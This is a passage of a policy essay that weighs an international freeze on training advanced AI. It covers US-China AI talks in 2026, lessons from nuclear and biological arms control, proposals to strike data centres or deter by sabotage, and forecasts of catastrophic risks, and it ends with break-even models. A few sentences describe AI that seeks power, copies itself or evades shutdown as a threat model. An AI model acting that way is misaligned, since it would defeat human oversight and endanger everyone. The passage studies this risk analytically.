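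Monitoring can create some of the missing will, because part of each government's reluctance comes from fear that the other will cheat. The rest depends on what leaders believe about the prize. Suppose secretly building superintelligence is worth 20 if it stays under control and −100 if it kills everyone, including the cheat. Complying is worth 3, as before. Even with no inspectors, cheating stops being worthwhile once the leaders put the chance of extinction above about 14 per cent:

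20 × (1 − q) − 100 × q < 3, so q > 17/120

Friedman doubts that more information would bring China's leaders to such a view. They may understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger one that foreigners inspect. The AI Frontiers essay counters that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at their nuclear bases after decades of hostility. That precedent doesn't show that fear of AI would grow in Washington and Beijing at the same time, or before a dangerous system existed.

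### Where diplomacy stands

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments talked about AI several times but did not agree to limit it. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Before their next meeting, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to start creating time for control of AI to catch up with its abilities.

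That meeting, in Washington from 23 to 25 September, produced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says the dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the Chinese and American texts, which are almost the same except that the American one uses Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts told the network that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

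Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he also opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. They discussed superintelligence without defining it, and Washington had tightened its chip export limits just before the talks, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

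Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the most specific result orally the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

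At home, the US government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps don't limit training, but auditors could one day help verify such a limit.

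The American public seems more cautious than its government. In a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 per cent said superhuman AI should be built only after it is proven safe, or never. The institute campaigns for that position, and agreeing with the principle is easier than accepting a freeze that might lead to lost jobs, lost savings or military action.

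A full freeze is therefore a long way off, but smaller agreements look possible. Friedman suggests crisis hotlines, advance notice of large projects, limited inspections of civilian data centres and joint tests for particular dangers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would gain from sharing safety tests, partly because Chinese researchers may make the next breakthrough in testing.

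### What happened to earlier agreements

Nuclear inspectors have detected cheating that governments then failed to stop. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors found that its plutonium samples did not match its declaration, which suggested it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When they asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused, and it then announced it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision and later accepted a freeze on its reactor in return for fuel and other aid. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

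Inspectors have also missed whole programmes. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites but did not learn of its large secret uranium enrichment programme until after the Gulf War. The agency later gained broader powers and began to analyse dust for traces of nuclear material.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran failed for political reasons. Iran limited its enrichment and admitted inspectors, who repeatedly reported that it was complying. The United States withdrew in 2018 anyway, and Iran later enriched uranium to close to weapons grade. This is good evidence for Friedman's objection, since the deal failed even though the monitoring worked.

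Force has had mixed results against Iran. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, after which inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The two countries attacked Iran again in 2026. In November Trump and Xi were still discussing how to return oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz to normal, according to BigGo Finance.

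The worst failure concerned biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, which has no inspectorate, and soon afterwards secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. This suggests that informants might not quickly expose a large secret AI project, at least in a state that punishes them severely.

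Some arms control agreements have worked for a long time. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases for more than two decades. But in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges under New START, the last such treaty, which expired in February 2026. Governments had abandoned several other agreements before 2023, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes. Arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks, an online security journal.

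### Are chips easier to control?

AI chips are easier to control than nuclear material or pathogens in some ways and harder in others.

| | Nuclear material | Pathogens | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | states with reactors or enrichment plants | many laboratories, and nature | a few companies with a very short supply chain |
| Can a violator multiply it? | only with a large plant | yes, by growing it | no, but anyone can copy a trained model |
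| Signs of secret work | radioactive traces | very few | power use and heat, at large sites |
| How long a hidden stock lasts | thousands of years for plutonium | decades, if frozen | perhaps five years in constant use |
| Civilian use | power stations and some medicine | medical research | much of the digital economy |

Chips are easiest to control at the factory and much harder once they are in use. A power station does not need weapons-grade uranium, so inspectors who find some in a country that has promised not to build a bomb have good reason for alarm. They could not infer a violation of a computing freeze from the presence of an H100 in a data centre alone, because the chip also has permitted uses.

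*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology is deeply embedded in both military and civilian use and inspectors can't easily tell the two uses apart. AI chips fit that description. Methods for verifying what chips are doing therefore matter more to a freeze than comparable methods did to nuclear treaties.

### Striking a data centre

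If sanctions failed, governments could attack the hardware. In a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an international ban on large training runs and said governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", including in countries outside the agreement. He wanted governments to fear a violation of the ban more than a war.

Yudkowsky reasons that if a data centre will probably kill everyone on Earth, a country that leaves it alone will probably lose its whole population anyway, so even a threat of nuclear retaliation should not deter a strike on it. He later explained that he was not proposing to use nuclear weapons first. He wanted countries to announce their intentions clearly, because wars can start when one side misjudges what the other will tolerate. He acknowledged that striking a country that never signed the treaty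 would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a doubtful precedent. Iraq then put more effort into the secret enrichment programme that inspectors missed, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site but held back, largely because a war could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. A strike on China or Russia would be far more dangerous, because both have nuclear weapons and North Korea had not yet tested one.

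A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's article objected that governments have rarely used force over nuclear treaties, and have never seriously considered risking a nuclear exchange to prevent a violation. Others replied that all serious treaties ultimately rest on force. Another commenter thought the disagreement depended on whether the risk from AI is closer to 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

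### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to break treaties that have no force behind them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose using the threat of sabotage to deter any state from seeking AI dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and model it on nuclear deterrence. A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would first sabotage the project covertly, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Neither state would try to build it because each would expect the other to respond this way.

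*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and could reliably disrupt it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that states would need a recognisable point at which they could still intervene in time. Dangerous progress in AI may not offer one. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the resulting confrontations could be more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules would be much less clear.

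*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* argues that MAIM never reaches a stable balance and invites miscalculation. Friedman similarly argues that Plan A's deliberately vulnerable data centres could lead each side to attack first in a crisis or false alarm, for fear of losing the chance.

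Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its AI lead into permanent dominance. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other with or without an agreed framework, and that clear rules would make this less dangerous. That is a good argument for hotlines and agreed warning signs. It also favours a treaty with inspectors, who would give each side better information than spies alone before it decided whether to attack.

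### When would a strike save lives?

A strike can be justified only if the deaths it is expected to avert from AI exceed the deaths it is expected to add through war. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the test is:

a × r × s × 8 billion > w × D + c

- a is the chance that the site really is a dangerous project
- r is the chance that such a project would kill everyone if left alone
- s is the share of that risk the strike would remove
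- w is the chance of nuclear war that the strike adds
- D is the number of deaths in that war
- c is the number of people the strike itself kills

Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence agencies are 80 per cent sure of the site, a strike would remove a quarter of the risk, and a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people. The strike might kill 1,000 people, which makes almost no difference to the calculation.

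| Chance that the project would kill everyone (%) | Expected deaths averted | Break-even added chance of nuclear war (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million | 0.8 |
| 10 | 160 million | 8 |
| 50 | 800 million | 40 |

At a 10 per cent risk of extinction, a strike that added a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war would avert 160 million expected deaths and add 100 million. If it added a 10 per cent chance, it would add 200 million, more than it averted. The case for the strike would be stronger if the count included the future generations that extinction would prevent.

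The result depends as much on the accuracy of the intelligence and the effect of the strike as on the danger of AI. If the agencies were only 20 per cent sure, the break-even figures would fall to a quarter of those in the table. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons programmes that no longer existed, shows how badly such judgements can go wrong. The benefit of a strike would also shrink if the country rebuilt in secret or another country soon built the same thing.

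A strike could pass this test fairly easily if the target had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. A strike on China, Russia or the United States would pass only if the estimated danger from AI were very high and there were good reason to expect no nuclear response. A government that thought its project was safe would see the strike as unprovoked aggression and be more likely to retaliate, so a strike would be most dangerous where the two sides disagreed most about the risk from AI.

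## How large are the other catastrophic risks?

The case for striking a data centre depended on the chance that its AI would kill everyone and the death toll of a nuclear war, and nobody can look up either number. Choosing between a freeze and protection against other threats raises the same difficulty. Scientists can measure how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but they have no past superintelligence to study. The evidence on other threats falls somewhere between these two.

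Forecasters also define harm differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, calls an event a global catastrophe if it kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. It counts a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), estimated the risk of "existential catastrophe", meaning anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential. That includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so his figures are not directly comparable with forecasts of extinction alone.

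Most of the comparable estimates come from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts on various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting events up to two years ahead.

### Asteroids and volcanoes

Craters and telescope surveys give a fairly good estimate of how often asteroids hit Earth. An asteroid about 10 kilometres across, like the one that wiped out most dinosaurs, hits roughly once in 100 million years, or one chance in a million per century. Very large volcanic eruptions are more common. One geological estimate puts the average gap between them at about 17,000 years, which gives a 0.6 per cent chance per century. Estimates of how many people such an eruption would kill are a matter of judgement.

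The age of our species gives a rough limit on all natural causes of extinction together. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If r is the risk of natural extinction per century, then:

chance of surviving this long = (1 − r)^3000

If natural causes had a 0.1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity each century, our chance of surviving the roughly 300,000 years we have existed would be only 5 per cent, so the true risk is probably lower. This calculation may understate the risk, because only a species that had survived could make it. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes other than disease at 0.0043 per cent. Our long survival can't be used to estimate the risk from dangers that people created recently.

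### Nuclear war

The only nuclear attacks in war took place in August 1945. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, forecasters disagreed about how to turn those attacks into a rate. Some counted one or two attacks in 77 years. Others counted none, either because they considered the Second World War exceptional or because Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far short of a global catastrophe.

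The 81 years without nuclear war put only a loose limit on the yearly risk. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if something has not happened in n years, its yearly risk is probably below 3/n. For 81 years that limit is 3.7 per cent, and a constant risk at that level would mean a 94 per cent chance of nuclear war by 2100. Forecasters also considered near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, but they had to guess how close each one came to war. *Nuclear weapons*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts typical estimates for some kind of nuclear war at 0.25 to 2.5 per cent a year. If the risk stayed constant, the chance by 2100 would be 17 to 85 per cent.

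The damage is uncertain too. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, but researchers can test their models of this "nuclear winter" only against imperfect substitutes such as volcanic eruptions. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite an estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman expects a milder winter and better emergency measures, but still billions of deaths. Some scientists doubt the climate effects would be so severe.

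In the tournament, nuclear experts put the probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 8 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 4 per cent. The gap was wider for extinction, which the experts thought about seven times as likely as the superforecasters did. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some forecasters thought extinction very unlikely even after a full-scale war, because the Southern Hemisphere and remote islands would probably not be targets.

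A newer study used a lower threshold. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about a nuclear event that killed at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave it 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*

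### Pandemics

Epidemics have a longer record. Bridget Williams, who analysed the tournament's biological forecasts, reports that teams most often estimated a historical chance of 0.3 to 0.35 per cent a year for a disease that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. At that rate, the chance by 2100 would be 20 to 24 per cent. Most forecasters gave a lower figure because of vaccines, antibiotics and better general health. Superforecasters gave a natural disease a 1 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100.

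Forecasters estimating the risk from engineered diseases had almost no record to extrapolate from, only Japan's germ attacks on China in the Second World War and a few disputed earlier cases. They disagreed about how hard it would be to make a virus both very deadly and very contagious, and many doubted that a state would want a weapon it couldn't aim. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the median probability of a catastrophe from an engineered disease by 2100 as 0.8 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among biology experts. For extinction, the medians were 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent.

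However, only seven biology experts answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly through groups worried about existential risk. They also kept these questions out of the debates because they feared participants would describe dangerous methods.

### Climate change

Climate change has the best physical models of any of these threats. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, with a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Forecasts of how much people will emit and how well they will adapt rely on judgement.

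The World Health Organization has estimated that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. That is 1.25 million deaths over five years, far below the 800 million that would count as a global catastrophe. A threshold based on deaths over a short period leaves out much of the harm from climate change, which is spread over decades and includes lost homes, farmland and species. The tournament's published comparison of risks has no figure for climate change. Ord put the existential risk from climate change at about 0.1 per cent over a century, the same as his estimate for nuclear war.

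Warming could also contribute to other disasters, such as famine or war between countries short of water. Some of the tournament's teams expected climate change and shifts in land use to help new diseases emerge.

### Artificial intelligence

For AI there is neither a record of disasters nor a physical model, so forecasters usually break the danger into steps. Ord multiplied a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20 per cent chance that it would lead to existential catastrophe, which gives 10 per cent. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used more steps, all before 2070:

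- a 65 per cent chance that people can build AI that plans and acts strategically
- an 80 per cent chance of strong incentives to build and use it
- a 40 per cent chance that safe versions are much harder to make than tempting unsafe ones
- a 65 per cent chance that some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, and multiplied together they give about 14 per cent. Carlsmith first put the chance of existential catastrophe at 5 per cent and later at more than 10 per cent. Writing out the steps lets readers see where they disagree, but small changes at several steps can produce a large change in the result.

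Surveys of AI researchers give similar numbers. In a 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, and a larger survey in 2023 found the same median. Shulman and Thornley warn that small changes in wording implausibly changed machine learning researchers' answers to an earlier survey.

The newest figures come from an expert panel surveyed in May and June 2026 and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gives an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 a 2 per cent chance if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a 10 per cent chance if AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

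The table combines these results with those of the tournament. Some of the figures come from Rose Hadshar's summary. All the figures are percentages, and all except Ord's are group medians. A dash means the sources used here give no figure.

| Threat | Global catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Global catastrophe by 2100, experts | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, experts | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
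|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (2022) | 2.1 | 12 | 0.38 | 3 | 10 |
| AI, slow progress (2026) | – | 2 | – | – | – |
| AI, rapid progress (2026) | – | 10 | – | – | – |
| Nuclear weapons | 4 | 8 | 0.074 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Engineered disease | 0.8 | 3 | 0.01 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Natural disease | 1 | – | 0.0018 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Climate change | – | – | – | – | 0.1 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.05 | – | 0.0043 | – | 0.01 |
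| Any cause (2022) | 9 | 20 | 1 | 6 | 17 |
| Any cause, rapid AI progress (2026) | – | 15 | – | – | – |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Which threat ranks higher therefore depends on whether a government most wants to prevent catastrophe or extinction.

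The tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 3 per cent, less than a third of the 10 per cent in MIRI's argument.

### Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI

The two groups were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group moved the other much in four months of argument, even with prizes for persuasive reasoning.

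The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive debate, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In spring 2023 it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

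The two groups understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well. They also agreed about much of the technology. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Their estimates of the risk over the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery.

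The two sides also began from different precedents. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The worried group pointed out that large mammals had often gone extinct after the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species. This group also put more trust in long theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. The sceptics gave a 1 per cent chance that by 2030 independent testers would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk about tenfold.

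AI has improved faster since 2023 than most people expected, which weakens part of the sceptical case. It is still unclear whether very capable AI would try to harm humanity, or how quickly it could.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The Forecasting Research Institute has checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and AI experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well on these questions were neither more nor less worried about the long term than the rest. So we can't use these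 results to decide whose figures for 2100 to trust.

They do suggest that the superforecasters' 2022 estimate for AI is out of date. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded raised their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent when told to assume that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Their accuracy may reflect good judgement, but superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed such questions together, which gave them an advantage in guessing each other's answers.

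Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a public survey alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in…") estimated extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An employee of the institute confirmed that the size of the effect surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among experts and superforecasters. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events.

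Even the estimates of nuclear risk are inconsistent. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, another group gave only a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear disaster one-eightieth that size by 2045. The smaller disaster should be much more likely, and the deadline being five years earlier can't explain why its estimate is lower.

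The estimates are still good evidence that human-made threats are far greater than those from asteroids and volcanoes, and that many informed people don't consider the danger from AI negligible. But they are too imprecise to rank risks of similar size. A government that preferred nuclear arms control to AI safety because 4 is larger than 2.1 would be relying on a difference smaller than the likely error.

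### How AI could make other disasters more likely

The best evidence concerns biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test. Most participants expected AI to do this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

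A practical trial was more reassuring. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with both AI and the internet, 5.2 per cent finished all three, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues found in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters then lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

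The two results are compatible, because a model can supply a great deal of knowledge about viruses without being able to teach a beginner to handle cells. But only about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. It also used models from mid-2025. Forecasters said that if a later trial found AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents may now help in other ways, since they could combine several specialised biological tools and control automated laboratories.

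*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a lone attacker. If AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

Safeguards might remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds, without a freeze. In the 2025 study, experts put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They lowered that estimate to 0.4 per cent if companies kept their models closed and hard to misuse, and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. That reduction would be hard to achieve now that anyone can download capable models.

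The 2026 panel expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, or $70 billion if it is rapid. The panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, most probably through errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

The link between AI and nuclear war rests more on argument than on data. Nuclear powers deter one another because each could strike back after an attack. AI that found hidden submarines or disabled command networks could threaten that ability and tempt one side to strike first. AI might also give leaders less time to think. But better analysis by AI could help officers recognise a false alarm like the one in 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles.

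### How AI could make them less likely

AI could help scientists design vaccines and detect outbreaks sooner. The same panel's forecasts for ordinary diseases suggest how many lives it might save. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would help much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep existing treatments from reaching patients.

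If that benefit grew steadily from zero in 2026, rapid progress would save about 14 million lives by 2050. The panel also thought rapid progress would raise the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2050 from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, which amounts to at least 32 million extra expected deaths. The comparison shows that neither the benefit nor the risk is trivial, though it covers only three diseases and ignores what happens after 2050.

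AI can help limit climate change by improving power grids, buildings and the search for battery materials, but data centres use a great deal of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that existing AI tools could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035 if industries adopted them widely, which is more than data centres would add. The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about clean technology even without counting on AI.

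### Why separate totals mislead

If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, the deaths could be counted in the table under AI, engineered disease, or both. The 2026 panel disagreed about this. Some members thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of disaster that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others treated war and disease as separate dangers.

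Adding up the rows is therefore unsafe. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5 per cent estimate for full-scale nuclear war over a century:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent

This assumes the risks are independent. Shulman and Thornley think any plausible connection between them would change the total only a little. They may be right about the total, but a government can't infer from it how restraining AI would affect the other risks.

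The 2026 figures suggest that the risk of catastrophe by 2100 from causes other than AI is about 5 per cent, whether AI progress is rapid or slow. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk from any cause at 15 per cent and from AI at 10. With slow progress, the AI figure was 2 per cent, and experts attributed roughly 30 per cent of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of nearly 7. The 5 per cent is rough because medians don't subtract exactly. Perhaps the experts thought AI's good and bad effects on war and disease would cancel out. Or perhaps they had already counted AI-assisted wars and pandemics under AI, in which case slower progress would also prevent some of those.

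Slow progress also differs from a freeze. Under a training freeze, people could keep using models that already match virologists on a written test, but no better models would become available for medicine. To judge a freeze, a government would need forecasts of total risk with and without it, which none of these surveys collected.

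## What would an imperfect freeze be worth?

Without such forecasts, anyone judging a freeze has to start from assumptions. The first model below uses invented numbers to show which assumptions matter most and how reliable a freeze would have to be to do more good than harm.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that without a freeze AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. A ten-year freeze that holds gives researchers time to halve this to 5 per cent. Waiting also has a cost, because safe superintelligence could have protected people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. Let the wait add 1 percentage point of risk, whether or not the freeze holds. If h is the chance that the freeze holds, and F is the AI risk in per cent if it fails, then:

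total risk with a freeze = 5 × h + F × (1 − h) + 1

The freeze is worth having if the total is below 10, which requires:

h > (F − 9) / (F − 5)

If a failed freeze holds back careful developers while a less careful one takes the lead, the AI risk might rise to 15 per cent. The freeze would then need at least a 60 per cent chance of holding. If failure leaves the AI risk at 10 per cent, a 20 per cent chance is enough.

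| AI risk if the freeze fails (%) | Chance of holding needed to break even (%) |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 43 |
| 15 | 60 |
| 20 | 73 |

The effect of a failure therefore matters as much as the chance of one. If a freeze has an even chance of holding and the risk after failure is 15 per cent, the total risk is 11 per cent, slightly worse than with no freeze. Governments could reduce the total to 10 per cent by raising the chance of holding to 60 per cent or by lowering the risk after failure to 13 per cent.

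The 15 per cent case represents a common objection. The think tank AEI, quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), warns that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The paper responds with a game-theoretic model in which countries can want a moratorium for selfish reasons, once the harm from losing control exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy. If leaders came to see the danger that way, a freeze would be more likely to hold.

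A failed freeze need not be so harmful. Suppose the freeze restrained every developer equally for five years and then collapsed. If safety research had progressed steadily, the AI risk would by then be about 7 per cent, and the freeze would have been worthwhile despite failing. The result would be worse if chips had piled up or a secret project had got ahead during the freeze. These possibilities are a strong reason for a freeze to limit chip production as well as training.

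Plan A puts the chance that its own agreement would fail at 48 per cent. A freeze with the same chance of failure would be worthwhile only if the AI risk after a failure were below about 13 per cent.

The other assumptions matter too. If ten years of research cut the AI risk only to 8 per cent, a freeze would need an 86 per cent chance of holding to be worthwhile in the pessimistic case, up from 60 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance in the milder one, up from 20 per cent. If a freeze can at best halve the AI risk and waiting adds 1 percentage point of risk, a freeze is worthwhile only if the AI risk starts above 2 per cent.

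However, one percentage point is probably too high an estimate of the risk from waiting. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' medians implied a risk of extinction from causes other than AI of roughly 3 per cent by 2100, or about 0.4 percentage points a decade. Using the lower figure, the two break-even chances fall to 54 and 8 per cent.

### Lives lost while waiting

The model covers only extinction, but people would also die of ordinary causes during a freeze, and superintelligence might have saved some of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. That comes to about 620 million over ten years.

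A freeze that was certain to hold and that cut the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points would avert 400 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. If superintelligence could end nearly all ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived, the delay would cause more deaths than the freeze averted. That assumption is extreme, because new treatments need trials, factories and clinics. Forecasters expect rapid AI progress to save only about 14 million lives from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria by 2050. The number of deaths caused by waiting therefore depends mainly on whether superintelligence could stop ageing, and how quickly.

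### Bostrom's model

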